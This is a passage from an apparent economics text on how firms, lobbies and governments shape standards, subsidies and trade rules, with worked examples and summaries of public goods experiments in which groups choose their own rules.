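The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where firms were developing new products, and close to zero in some other areas. A general slowdown at the IETF would not easily explain this pattern. Standards with academic or nonprofit authors also took about five months longer, relative to the comparison documents, though the difference is smaller and no longer statistically significant within groups. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise.

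These results support the prediction that vested interest causes delay, but they don't show that firms are fighting a war of attrition. In Simcoe's own model, everyone can see the quality of each proposal, proposals improve over time, and firms can make concessions to win support. This model also predicts longer delays when stakes are high and firms lose a lot by making concessions.

The results also don't show that delay selects better proposals. Simcoe found in earlier drafts of the paper that standards that took longer received more citations, but an important standard may attract both more citations and more conflict, whatever its quality.

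### When a firm can start a standards war

So far, both firms have stayed in the committee, but in Balzer and Schneider's *Persuading to Participate* (2021), a firm can veto the standards body by refusing to take part, which starts a standards war. This war is the default game, and each firm has private information that affects how the war would go. Balzer and Schneider find that the best standards body may be one that some firms veto, and that firms can deter vetoes by releasing part of their private information.

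An invented example shows how both results can arise. An incumbent faces a newcomer whose product is ready with probability 1/2, and only the newcomer knows whether it is. In a standards war, the incumbent decides whether to invest heavily, and a newcomer with a product chooses between a small and a large launch. The payoffs to the incumbent and the newcomer are:

| | Newcomer not ready | Newcomer ready, small launch | Newcomer ready, large launch |
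| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent invests heavily | 10, 0 | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| Incumbent holds back | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

If the incumbent learns nothing before the war, it invests heavily, a ready newcomer keeps its launch small, and the incumbent's expected payoff is 6.5. If the incumbent learns whether the newcomer is ready, it holds back against a ready one, which responds with a large launch. The incumbent's payoff is then 1 or 10, with an average of 5.5. As in the earlier cartel example, information hurts the firm that receives it because its rival reacts.

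Now suppose that a common standard would give the incumbent 2 and a ready newcomer 6, and that the firms can't change this division with payments. If the newcomer isn't ready, the incumbent goes ahead alone and gets 10, so it gets 6 on average from taking part in the standards body. If the newcomer always joins, the incumbent learns nothing from its decision and prefers the 6.5 it expects from a war. But if the newcomer joins when it is ready and vetoes the standards body when it isn't, the incumbent learns whether the newcomer is ready. It then expects only 5.5 from refusing, so it takes part. A ready newcomer also wants to join, since a veto would make it look unready and leave it with 3.

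Releasing information can replace the veto. If talks fail, a ready newcomer would want to publish a beta version of its product, because the incumbent would then hold back. The incumbent expects this, so it joins the talks even if the newcomer always does.

A less conclusive demonstration can be an even stronger deterrent. Suppose one in nine unready newcomers could also produce a convincing demo. A newcomer with a demo would then be ready with probability 0.9, and the incumbent would still hold back. Because it would sometimes hold back against a rival with nothing to sell, its expected payoff from refusing would fall to about 5.2.

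Simcoe's data can't be used to test these predictions, because the drafts he studies were already in the committee. A test would need information on firms that stayed out and on what their rivals knew about them.

### Choosing a friendly standards body

A sponsor may also be able to choose among standards bodies. In a 2006 model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, a standards body mainly certifies a technology to its users. Some bodies are friendlier to sponsors than others, and a sponsor chooses the friendliest one whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the technology.

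Suppose a technology's value to users is equally likely to be anything from −14 to 6, and a standards body can find out the value. A body that cared only about users would approve the technology if its value was above 0, which happens 30% of the time. The technology's sponsor would rather go to a body that approves any value above −6, which raises the chance of approval to 60%. Approved technologies would then be worth 0 on average, just enough for users to adopt them.

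A sponsor whose technology is worth between −12 and 8 can use a body that approves anything above −8, which gives it an 80% chance of approval. Better technologies therefore go to friendlier bodies. A sponsor can get the same advantage by making concessions to users, such as cheaper licenses.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, test this model with data on standards bodies' rules. They examine how the friendliness of the chosen body relates to the quality of the standard. They also find that the relationship between concessions and friendliness to users is weaker where sponsors have few bodies to choose from, which makes sense because they then can't find a close match. These are correlations, so other differences between industries could account for some of them.

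The IETF has few competitors in Internet infrastructure, so it is not a good place to test the model. The lack of competitors also makes it unlikely that Simcoe's estimates reflect sponsors moving to friendlier standards bodies.

### Patents that firms reveal late

A firm may also know that it holds a patent on part of a proposed standard. If it reveals the patent only after other firms have built products around the standard, it can charge them more than it could have when they were still free to choose something else. The US Federal Trade Commission has accused several firms of doing this, including Dell, which agreed to license its patent for free.

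*Patent Disclosure in Standard Setting* (Ganglmair and Tarantino, 2011) models two competitors who take turns improving a standard. Each improvement makes the next one possible with probability p, and the process ends if a firm has no new idea or keeps its idea to itself. A firm that has not disclosed its patent by then loses the right to charge for it.

Suppose the patent holder could charge 10 if it disclosed in round 1, 18 in round 3 and 24 in round 5. Reaching its next turn takes two more ideas, each of which arrives with probability p, so when p = 0.8 the chance of reaching it is 0.64. Waiting until round 3 is worth 0.64 × 18 = 11.5 and waiting until round 5 is worth 0.64² × 24 = 9.8, so it discloses in round 3. When p = 0.9, the values are 14.6 and 15.7, so it waits until round 5. Firms therefore delay disclosure longer when the process is more productive, which is also when their patents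 can do the most damage.

The rival doesn't know whether there is a patent, and it will stop contributing if it becomes too suspicious. A patent holder who expects this discloses earlier. Fiercer competition between the two firms makes early disclosure more likely, because the rival then has more to gain by keeping its ideas to itself.

The penalty for late disclosure is essential because, if firms could still charge after the process ended, they would always wait until then to disclose. To test the model's predictions about timing, a researcher would need to know both when a firm recognized that its patent was relevant and when it disclosed the patent.

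### Why it is hard to compare the routes

Firms use every route to a standard, but there is little evidence on which works best. Farrell and Simcoe's survey cites a study of 250 standards in a typical laptop. Industry consortia had produced 44% of them, formally accredited standards bodies 36% and individual companies 20%.

Comparing how long each route takes would also mislead, because firms choose a route to suit the problem. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, cited delays at the IETF as a main reason for founding a separate consortium for web standards. If firms take their easier decisions to consortia and leave the hard ones to older bodies, consortia will look faster even if their rules have no effect on speed.

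A better test would be to find a standards body that gave neutral members a tie-breaking vote in some committees but not others. If Farrell and Simcoe's model is right, the change should save the most time where firms have the most at stake. To find out whether it also led to worse standards, researchers would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how important each standard is.

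## How are subsidies set when those affected shape the scheme?

Firms can write an industry standard by themselves, but only a government can tax people to pay for a subsidy. The three firms in the first example of rule choice voted on a subsidy. Firms can also influence a scheme by paying politicians, hiding what regulators have learned, or refusing support until the terms improve. Governments often consider what other governments are offering when they set subsidies.

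### Paying for protection

In *Protection For Sale*, Grossman and Helpman (1992) model a government that sets tariffs and export subsidies while industry lobbies offer it money. Each lobby promises a payment that depends on which policy the government chooses. The lobbies resemble designers of competing mechanisms, except that they all make offers to a single participant, the government. The government cares about both these payments and voters' welfare, and *a* is the weight it gives to a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of payments.

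To see how high a tariff will go, suppose the government considers raising the domestic price of an imported good by one cent. Let X be domestic output, M imports, T the existing tariff per unit, and m the resulting fall in imports.

- Producers gain X cents.
- Consumers, who buy X + M units, lose X + M cents.
- Tariff revenue rises by M cents on the remaining imports but falls by T × m because there are fewer of them.

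For the country as a whole, everything cancels except the loss of T × m. Lobby members see it differently. Let α be the share of the population that belongs to some lobby, and let I be 1 if this industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't. Lobby members gain I × X as producers, and they bear a share α of the cost to consumers and taxpayers, which is X + T × m. Lobbies will pay exactly what their members gain from a small change, so the government keeps raising the tariff until

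(I − α)X − αTm = aTm.

In percentage terms, this becomes

t/(1 + t) = (I − α)/(a + α) × z/e,

where t is the tariff rate, z is output divided by imports, and e is the percentage by which imports fall when the price rises by 1%. For an exported good, t is an export subsidy.

Suppose the government values a dollar of welfare 4.5 times as much as a dollar of payments, half of the population belongs to a lobby, an industry's output is four times imports, and e is 2. If the industry has a lobby, the right-hand side is 0.5/5 × 2 = 0.2, so the tariff is 25%. If it has no lobby, the right-hand side is −0.2, and the government subsidizes imports by about 17%, because members of other lobbies pay the government to lower the prices of things they buy.

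An organized industry gets more protection when its output is large compared with imports, because its owners gain on more units and the country loses less trade. The reverse holds for an unorganized industry. In the model, trade is free if the government ignores payments, or if every industry has a lobby and everyone belongs to one.

Grossman and Helpman also show that lobbies may prefer the government to use trade policy even when it has cheaper ways to transfer income. If the government could move cash between groups at no loss, it could threaten to take a large amount from any lobby and give it to its rivals, and the lobbies would have to pay the government most of what they gained. Tariffs waste more as they rise, which limits how much the government can threaten to transfer. Like the players in Jackson and Wilkie's public good example, the lobbies could gain from a rule that restricts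 what they can bargain over.

### Is protection really for sale?

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also titled *Protection for Sale*, tested the formula on 107 US manufacturing industries in 1983. They measured the share of each industry's imports that faced barriers such as quotas or antidumping duties, rather than using tariffs, because governments negotiate tariffs with one another. Every industry gave money to politicians, often for reasons unrelated to trade, so Goldberg and Maggi counted an industry as organized only if its contributions exceeded a threshold.

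The pattern broadly matched the model. Protection rose with imports in unorganized industries and fell with imports in organized ones, though the second result was not statistically significant. Other variables that economists had used to explain protection, such as industry concentration, added almost no explanatory power, although employment and unemployment came closest.

The government seemed to care surprisingly little about money. Goldberg and Maggi's main estimates imply that it valued a dollar of welfare about 70 times as much as a dollar of contributions, and that 88% of the population belonged to a lobby, though the membership estimate is imprecise. In their 1997 working version, the ratio was between 50 and 88. With a ratio of 70 and a membership of 88%, the organized industry in the example would get a tariff of less than 0.5%. To get a 10% tariff, its output would have to be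 more than 100 times its imports.

Goldberg and Maggi attribute the estimate to the openness of the US economy. On average, only 13% of an industry's imports faced a barrier, and the model can account for so little protection only if the government cares a great deal about welfare. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

Poor measurement could explain part of the puzzle, but probably not much of it. The share of imports that face a barrier doesn't measure how severe the barrier is. For cars the share was 7%, although limits on Japanese imports had roughly the effect of a 60% tariff. But when Goldberg and Maggi tripled all the measured barriers, the estimated weight on welfare fell only to about 52.

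A more basic worry is that the test may not distinguish lobbying from other explanations. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) shows that a simpler model, in which protection responds to import surges, can produce similar estimates. The data therefore fit Grossman and Helpman's formula but give limited support to the lobbying explanation behind it.

### Paying a regulator to stay quiet

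In Grossman and Helpman's model, the government knows what each policy would do for each industry. But a firm often knows more about its costs than the government does, and the government relies on an agency to learn about them. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) study *regulatory capture*, in which the agency comes to serve the firm it oversees. The agency sometimes finds evidence that the firm's costs are low. It can't invent such evidence, but it can hide what it finds, and the firm may pay it to do so.

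In an invented example, a government needs a project that would cost a firm 30 or 26, with equal probability, if its managers made no effort to save money. For the managers, the effort needed to cut the cost by x is equivalent to losing x²/20. The government's contract for a high-cost firm covers its costs and lets it keep a share b of whatever it saves below 30, with a lump sum set so that the firm just breaks even. The managers then cut costs by 10b, so the project costs less when the firm keeps a larger share.

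However, a low-cost firm that poses as a high-cost one starts 4 below the benchmark and gains 4b without doing anything. Unless the agency has evidence, the government must offer a low-cost firm a fixed price that leaves it at least 4b. Suppose the agency finds evidence half of the time when costs are low. If the agency is honest, the government spends least on average by setting b at 0.8.

Now suppose the firm can bribe the agency but wastes half of any bribe in disguising it, perhaps as a well-paid job later. A low-cost firm would give up 3.2 to keep the evidence hidden, and the agency would gain 1.6 from that bribe. The government must therefore pay the agency at least 1.6 for evidence. Reducing b lowers this reward, and the government now does best to set b at 0.7.

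| | Share of savings a high-cost firm keeps | Low-cost firm's gain if the evidence stays hidden | Reward the agency needs | Government's expected spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest agency | 80% | 3.2 | 0 | 23.90 |
| Corruptible agency, same contract | 80% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 24.30 |
| Corruptible agency, weaker incentives | 70% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 24.28 |

Nobody pays a bribe in the last two cases, but the possibility of bribery still makes the project more expensive and the high-cost firm less efficient. In this example, changing the contract saves very little, and most of the cost of capture is the agency's reward. But the direction of the change holds more generally. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the best response to the threat of capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake. For a regulated firm, that means weaker incentives to cut costs, which an outsider might mistake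 for government carelessness with public money.

Laffont and Tirole also find that a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the government uninformed. In the example, the firm can get what it wants by paying the agency to stay silent. A taxpayers' group would want the agency to disclose its evidence, but the agency is already rewarded for disclosure and can't produce evidence it doesn't have. As Laffont and Tirole point out, the group willing to pay the most therefore doesn't necessarily have the most influence.

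### Rescue schemes that strong firms refuse

A firm can also affect a subsidy by turning it down. During a financial crisis, a government may offer to buy troubled assets or lend to firms that can't raise money. Private investors look at who accepts, so a refusal changes the terms on which they will deal with the firm, much as it changed how rivals behaved in the default games discussed earlier.

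In *Overcoming Adverse Selection*, Tirole (2011) analyzes firms that must sell an old asset to pay for a new project. Suppose the project costs 30 and would give the firm 50, none of which it can promise to investors. The asset is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and only the firm knows its value. At a price of 30, a firm sells if its asset is worth at most 50, because it also gains 20 from the project. The assets on sale are worth only 25 on average, so buyers would lose money. A higher price doesn't help, because each increase of 10 raises the average value by only 5. As a result, no firm can sell its asset to fund the project.

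Suppose the government offers 30 for any asset. If every firm with an asset worth up to 50 accepted, investors would know that the remaining assets were worth more than 50 and would bid above 30 for them. Some of the firms that accepted would then have done better to wait and sell to investors, so the government, in Tirole's phrase, "creates its own competition".

In equilibrium, firms with assets worth less than 10 sell to the government, and those with assets worth between 10 and 50 sell to investors. A firm that declines the government's offer shows that its asset is not among the worst. Both buyers pay 30, the average value of the assets that investors buy, so firms are indifferent between them. But Tirole shows that even a tiny chance of investors discovering each asset's true value would lead firms to divide in this way.

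The government pays 30 for assets worth 5 on average, but it buys from only a tenth of the firms, so it loses 2.5 per firm in the economy. Half of all firms can now invest, for a gain of 10 per firm. Banning private sales would save the government nothing, because it would then have to buy every asset worth up to 50. It would lose an average of 5 on each purchase and buy from half the firms, which is again a loss of 2.5 per firm in the economy.

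A small fall in the value of the worst assets can make a rescue worthwhile. If those assets were worth 10 instead of 0, investors would pay 30 without any help. If their value then fell to just below 10, the market would close completely, and the government could reopen it by buying very few assets. But firms that expect to be rescued have less reason to acquire good assets. The government would like to promise a less generous price in advance but would want to raise it once the crisis came, which is another case of limited commitment.

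Philippon and Skreta (2012), in *Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection*, study firms that borrow instead of selling assets. Suppose each firm needs a loan of 10 for a project with an expected gain of 2. A firm repays either in full or not at all, and its chance of repaying is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. Without government intervention, lenders demand a repayment of 16. Firms with more than a 75% chance of repaying expect to pay back more than the project is worth, so they don't borrow.

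To get every firm to invest, the government must bring the private repayment down to 12. Private lenders will accept 12 only if their borrowers repay with an average probability of 5/6. The government can achieve this by lending on the same terms to the weakest third of firms, at an average loss of 3 per loan, or 1 per firm in the economy. It could also lend to a random half of the stronger firms at no extra cost, because it would break even on those loans. The size of a scheme is therefore a poor guide to its cost, but the interest rate that private lenders charge indicates how much investment the scheme supports.

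The government can't save money by lending only to the best firms, because any loan that attracts a strong firm is even more attractive to a weaker one, which is less likely to repay it. Philippon and Skreta find that the cheapest scheme uses loans or loan guarantees, because private lenders also use debt. With these, the government can match the private terms exactly and avoid giving any firm more than it needs. In Tirole's model, the government can buy the old assets separately from the new project, which is why outright purchases can be best there.

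Tirole cites two cases from 2008 that fit the pattern. In the UK, mostly weaker banks took government support, while stronger ones such as Barclays raised money privately. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pressed nine leading banks to sell shares to the government. When every bank in a group accepts support, investors can't use acceptance to tell the weak banks from the strong.

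### When governments bid against one another

Now suppose that two US states compete for a plant, instead of one government setting the scheme. Hosting the plant is worth 10 to the first state and 6 to the second, but the firm would earn 3 more in the second. Without subsidies, the firm chooses the second state, and the total gain is 9. If the states can bid, the second offers up to 6, and the first wins by offering just over 9. The total gain rises to 10, but the states are left with only about 1 between them, compared with 6 without subsidies. If they could share the benefits, both would agree to ban subsidies, even though the ban would reduce the total gain.

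Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms* summarizes research that estimates an auction model of this kind, using data on state spending and individual subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017. Bidding may increase efficiency, but it is also often criticized as a race to the bottom, and the research allows for both possibilities. It is difficult to estimate how the two effects balance because nobody observes where a firm would have gone without the subsidy.

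Another reason for national governments to limit subsidies is that a subsidy can undo a promise to cut a tariff. In *Will International Rules on Subsidies Disrupt the World Trading System?*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) compare the subsidy rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) with the stricter ones of its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Suppose the world price of a good is 40, a country's output of it equals the price its producers receive, and the country's consumption equals 100 minus the price its consumers pay. The government wants an output of 50, perhaps to preserve jobs in a poor region.

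| Policy | Output | Consumption | Imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tariff of 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Tariff of 5 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Tariff of 5, with subsidies of 5 to producers and 5 to consumers | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Under GATT rules, a trading partner that had negotiated a tariff of 5 could complain if new subsidies reduced its access to the market, even if the subsidies broke no specific rule. The subsidies in the last row leave imports at 10, so the partner would have no grounds to complain. The government can therefore agree to the lower tariff and still reach its output target.

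Under WTO rules, the partner can also challenge the production subsidy itself. Without the subsidy, output would fall back to 45. A government that expects a challenge may keep its tariff at 10, and its partner then sells nothing. Bagwell and Staiger prove that governments with a full set of domestic taxes and subsidies can reach any efficient bargain of the relevant kind under GATT rules, but not always under WTO rules.

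The result depends on that full set of tools. If the government can subsidize only producers, it needs a tariff of 0 and a subsidy of 10 to get the outcome in the last row. But a tariff of 0 without a subsidy implies imports of 20, so adding the subsidy would give the partner grounds to complain. Bagwell and Staiger find that when complaints are also costly, negotiations under GATT rules always fall short of efficiency. The WTO rules can then be an improvement if subsidies matter little to an efficient outcome, but they do more harm than good if subsidies matter enough.

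### How large are the effects?

According to the OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026), Chinese firms received on average three to eight times as much in subsidies as competitors in OECD countries between 2005 and 2024. The OECD attributes to subsidies about 22% of the market share that expanding firms gained worldwide over the past two decades, and 60% of the gains made by Chinese firms.

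Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, use a model of world trade to estimate how these policies affect other countries. They put subsidies to goods industries between 2015 and 2023 at 1.8% of value added in China, 1.3% in the United States and 0.6% in the European Union. In the model, China's subsidy changes alone raise its exports in strategic sectors, such as electronics and pharmaceuticals, by about 12% in the long run, compared with about 2% for the United States or the European Union acting alone. When all countries' subsidies change together, American and European electronics exports fall by up to 7%.

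Subsidies can correct a market failure in this model because an industry becomes more productive as it grows. They raise real wages on average, but taxpayers lose more than workers gain. When the US and Chinese tariffs in force up to March 2026 are added, world real income falls by 0.3%.

The subsidy figures are rough. Rotunno and colleagues had spending data only from 2023 onward, so they estimated earlier amounts from the number of measures each government introduced. They also counted only direct transfers such as grants. The OECD reports that China relies heavily on cheap loans from state-linked lenders, so its support is probably higher than the figures show. The model also takes each government's policies as given, so it can't predict how one government would respond if another cut its subsidies.

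### What each model takes as given

| Model | What the players choose | What the model holds fixed | Where others treat it as chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grossman and Helpman | Payments to politicians, tariffs and export subsidies | Other countries' policies | Bagwell and Staiger |
| Laffont and Tirole | Bribes, the agency's report and the firm's contract | How much politicians favor the firm | Grossman and Helpman |
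| Tirole, and Philippon and Skreta | The rescue offer, who accepts it and the private terms | What the government can learn about each firm | Laffont and Tirole |
| Bagwell and Staiger | Tariffs, subsidies and complaints | Enforcement of the agreement | Maggi and Morelli |
| Rotunno and colleagues | Production and trade | Subsidies and tariffs | Bagwell and Staiger |

These choices can change the policy conclusions drawn from a model. Bagwell and Staiger judge an agreement by whether it gives each government what it wants, even when political pressure at home shapes what it wants. They acknowledge that a government might instead value an agreement for changing its dealings with its own citizens. If a government expects lobbies to push it into wasteful subsidies, it may welcome a strict ban, because the lobbies would then have little to pay for. Like Laffont and Tirole's weaker contract, the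 ban would give up some efficiency to reduce the stakes. The WTO rule that blocked a useful subsidy in the example could then be worth having, but only if the government worries more about its lobbies than about losing a policy it needs.

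## What happens in experiments where groups choose their own rules?

Data on governments and firms rarely show what would have happened under a different rule. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give similar groups the same problem and vary only how they get their rules. Most such experiments use a *public goods game*. For example, four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. A player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Without further rules, contributions usually decline as people repeat the game.

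### Moving to a group with sanctions

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between two versions of this game. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) describe the design and repeat the experiment in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. In the original, 84 participants in seven groups of 12 played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every participant chose a sanction-free or a sanctioning institution, then played the public goods game with the others who had made the same choice. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning institution, members saw one another's contributions and could spend these tokens on rewards, which gave the recipient one token for each token spent, or on punishments, which took away three.

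If all the players cared only about their own earnings, and knew this about one another, the choice of institution would make no difference. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would contribute in it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. The results contradict this prediction. Participants were reluctant to join the sanctioning institution at first, but 93% chose it in the last round. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens there, compared with 3.2 in the sanction-free institution, and earned 51.4 instead of 41.9. Since nearly everyone had joined the sanctioning institution, the high contributions can't be due to a few unusually cooperative people choosing it.

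In a group of 12, six punishers are enough to make free-riding unprofitable. A member who contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens but gets 2.67 less from the project, so she gains 17.33. If six others each spend one token to punish her, she loses 18.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. They decided in advance that it would count as a success if, in the last round, at least 75% of participants chose sanctions, including a majority in significantly more than half of the groups, and if both contributions and earnings were significantly higher with sanctions than without. Five of the seven labs met every criterion. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions. In Warsaw, 83% did, and they contributed 18 tokens on average, but they did not earn significantly more than participants without sanctions. With the same contributions and no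 punishment, they would have earned almost 51 tokens instead of 46, so punishment must have used up about five tokens per person even in the last round. People's willingness to join a group with sanctions therefore seems fairly robust, at least in Europe, but how much they gain depends on how much punishment the group still needs.

### An organization that outsiders can exploit

In that experiment, people who avoided sanctions also lost access to the contributions of those who accepted them. Often they would not. A country that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits when other countries cut their emissions. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, study this harder case, which resembles the subsidy scheme that fell apart once the cost-7 firm could opt out. Their model has three stages:

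1. Each player says whether she is willing to join an organization that punishes any member who contributes less than everything.
2. The willing players learn how many they are and vote on whether to set it up. A single no vote stops it.
3. Everyone plays the public goods game. The organization can't punish outsiders.

Suppose each player starts with w tokens, each token contributed returns a to every player, and the organization costs c in total. If it has s members and outsiders contribute nothing, each member gets asw − c/s. Without an organization, nobody contributes and everyone gets w. Members therefore gain only if

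asw − c/s > w.

Let s* be the smallest number of members for which this holds. In the experiment, there were four players with 20 points each, the organization cost 2, and a was either 0.4 or 0.65:

| Members | Each member's payoff (a = 0.4) | Each outsider's payoff (a = 0.4) | Each member's payoff (a = 0.65) | Each outsider's payoff (a = 0.65) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 20 | – | 20 |
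| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.33 | 44 | 38.33 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.50 | – | 51.50 | – |

So s* is 3 when a is 0.4, and 2 when a is 0.65. In equilibrium, players can form an organization of any size from s* to four, or none at all. Kosfeld and colleagues narrow this down by looking for a strict equilibrium, in which any player who did something else would be worse off. Only organizations with exactly s* members meet this condition. When a is 0.4 and all four players are willing, one of them can get 44 instead of 31.50 by dropping out. The other three will still go ahead, because they each get 23.33 with an organization and 20 without one. When only three are willing, none of them can gain by leaving, because the remaining two would get only 15 each from an organization and so wouldn't form one. The theory therefore predicts that some players will form an organization and the others will exploit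 it.

Kosfeld and colleagues tested this with 88 people in Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. To keep the experiment simple, the computer made members of an organization contribute everything. Another 76 people played without the option of forming one.

| | a = 0.4 | a = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted number of members | 3 | 2 |
| Attempts that led to an organization | 43% | 61% |
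| Organizations with the predicted number of members | 16% | 11% |
| Organizations with all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Approval rate when the predicted number were willing | 23% | 38% |
| Approval rate when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with the option of an organization | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution without the option | 5.0 | 12.4 |

As the theory predicted, few organizations had fewer than the minimum of s* members (1% when a was 0.4 and 4% when it was 0.65). But players rarely stopped at the minimum. They usually refused to set up an organization that left someone out, even though refusing cost them money. Players who were willing to join thought on average that there was more than a 60% chance that all four would join, so they had not simply miscounted.

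Fairness is one explanation for refusing a three-member organization. When a is 0.4, each member gains 3.33 points but ends up 20.67 points behind the outsider. A member willing to give up a sixth of a point to narrow that gap by one point would rather have no organization. When a is 0.65, refusing means giving up 18.33 points, and players did approve three-member organizations more often. But the same four people played together 20 times, so they may also have refused in order to press the outsider to join in the next round, and the experiment can't separate the two motives.

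The option of forming an organization doubled contributions when a was 0.4 but made no statistically significant difference when a was 0.65. Groups that failed to form an organization then contributed 8.5, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, so a failed attempt may reduce contributions.

### Does it matter who chose the rule?

Theorists who solve models of rule choice by backward induction usually assume that people behave the same way under a rule regardless of how it came about. This assumption is hard to test because groups that choose a rule differ from groups that reject it. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment that avoids this problem.

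In one experiment, 276 Brown University students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a random partner from their group in each of ten rounds. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other got 10. The students then voted on whether to impose a 12-point fine on anyone who defected against a cooperator. With the fine, such a defector gets only 48, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and cooperating earns more on average only if the partner has a more than about 94% chance of cooperating.

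After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority won, and a random draw settled ties. If it didn't, the computer decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether there was a fine and whether their votes had counted, but not how many people had voted for it. In the next round, they cooperated at these rates when there was a fine:

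| | The group's vote introduced the fine | The computer introduced the fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |
| Share who had voted for the fine | 76% | 52% |

The 22-point gap between 72% and 50% exaggerates the effect of choosing. Groups that voted for the fine contained more people who wanted it, and those people cooperated more even when the computer imposed it. If the groups that chose the fine had had the same mix of voters as the groups that had it imposed, they would have cooperated about 62% of the time. So roughly 10 of the 22 points come from who voted yes, and 12 come from choosing the rule. The random override makes this calculation possible because some people who voted for the fine got it from the computer rather than through the vote.

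At first, the effect appeared only among people who had voted for the fine. Dal Bó and colleagues also compared only groups whose votes were evenly split. Over the last ten rounds, cooperation in these groups was 52% where the vote introduced the fine and 44% where the computer did. With just 11 such groups, the difference was not statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that a successful vote tells people that others in their group want to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with another 148 students. When the computer imposed the fine, they told some groups that at least two of the four members had voted for it. Supporters of the fine in these groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below 82%, so information about the votes can explain only about a fifth of the gap.

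The vote may instead help people coordinate, as in Myerson's account of laws as focal points. *The Democracy Effect* provides some support for this. Using a different method, it confirms the effect in the 2010 data, but it finds no effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. A model that assigns exactly one equilibrium to each rule cannot account for a coordination effect of this kind.

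Nearly half of the students voted against the fine. That could be a reasonable choice, because someone who expects everyone to keep defecting has nothing to gain from the fine. But students with higher math scores were more likely to vote for it. In a later review of such experiments, Dal Bó describes another in which votes for efficient rules seem to depend on how well people understand the situation. Bad rules may therefore survive partly because voters don't understand the game, even when it is very simple.

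### Rules written from scratch

In these experiments, people could choose only from rules that the experimenter had written. For *Designing Institutions for Social Dilemmas*, Rockenbach and Wolff (2016) asked 24 economics students in Erfurt to write their own. During a ten-week seminar, the students worked in six teams of four, and each team wrote four sets of rules for a public goods game with 25 rounds. After the teams finished each set, the students played under the new rules in randomly formed groups. Part of their grade depended on how much the players earned under their team's rules, minus a charge for running those rules.

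The teams found that punishment can cost more than it brings in. Four players who never contribute earn 2,000 tokens in total over 25 rounds, and four who always contribute everything earn 3,200. One team's first set of rules punished low contributors. Players contributed 789 tokens, which added 473 to their total earnings, but the rules cost 848, so they ended with 1,625. For its second set, the team replaced punishment with background stories and personal messages. Contributions fell to 533, but the rules cost only 50, and players ended with 2,270.

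All six teams began with some form of punishment or redistribution, but only three still used it in their final rules. Just two of the 24 sets let players punish one another. Far more often, the rules automatically took tokens from the lowest contributor. Thirteen sets used moral appeals or invented stories, such as a claim that the project was a school in Afghanistan, although the players knew the stories had nothing to do with the game. Most also hid individual contributions. One team hid even the total and threatened the lowest contributor with a severe penalty unless the group contributed at least 834 tokens. The players contributed 1,271. The team then raised the target to 1,667, the players missed it by 120, and the penalty sharply reduced their earnings.

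Gürerk and colleagues' participants moved in large numbers to a system in which members punished one another, but it was the only kind of sanction available. Rockenbach and Wolff's students could have used it too, but mostly preferred automatic penalties. As with the menu of subsidies in the earlier example, people's choices depend on which options the designer offers. Rockenbach and Wolff's evidence is exploratory, however, because there were few teams, each set combined several rules, and the experimenters' charges affected which rules were worth using. The students were also writing rules to maximize other people's earnings, so we can't infer from their choices which rules a group with conflicting interests would accept.

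### When people know what they want from the rule

There is less evidence on choices among rules when people have private information. Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, studied 150 people in Mannheim who decided in groups of three whether to carry out a public project. In one version, the project was worth −3, −1, 1 or 3 euros to each member, with equal probability, and members knew only their own valuation. In each round, they chose between two of these four ways to decide:

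- A majority vote.
- A coin toss.
- No project, whatever the members wanted.
- The AGV mechanism, a version of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's efficient mechanism for public goods. Members report their valuations, and the project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. Payments between members make each of them take account of how their report can be expected to affect the others.

The computer then picked one member at random and used that person's choice. People chose before learning their valuations in the first 12 rounds and after learning them in the last six.

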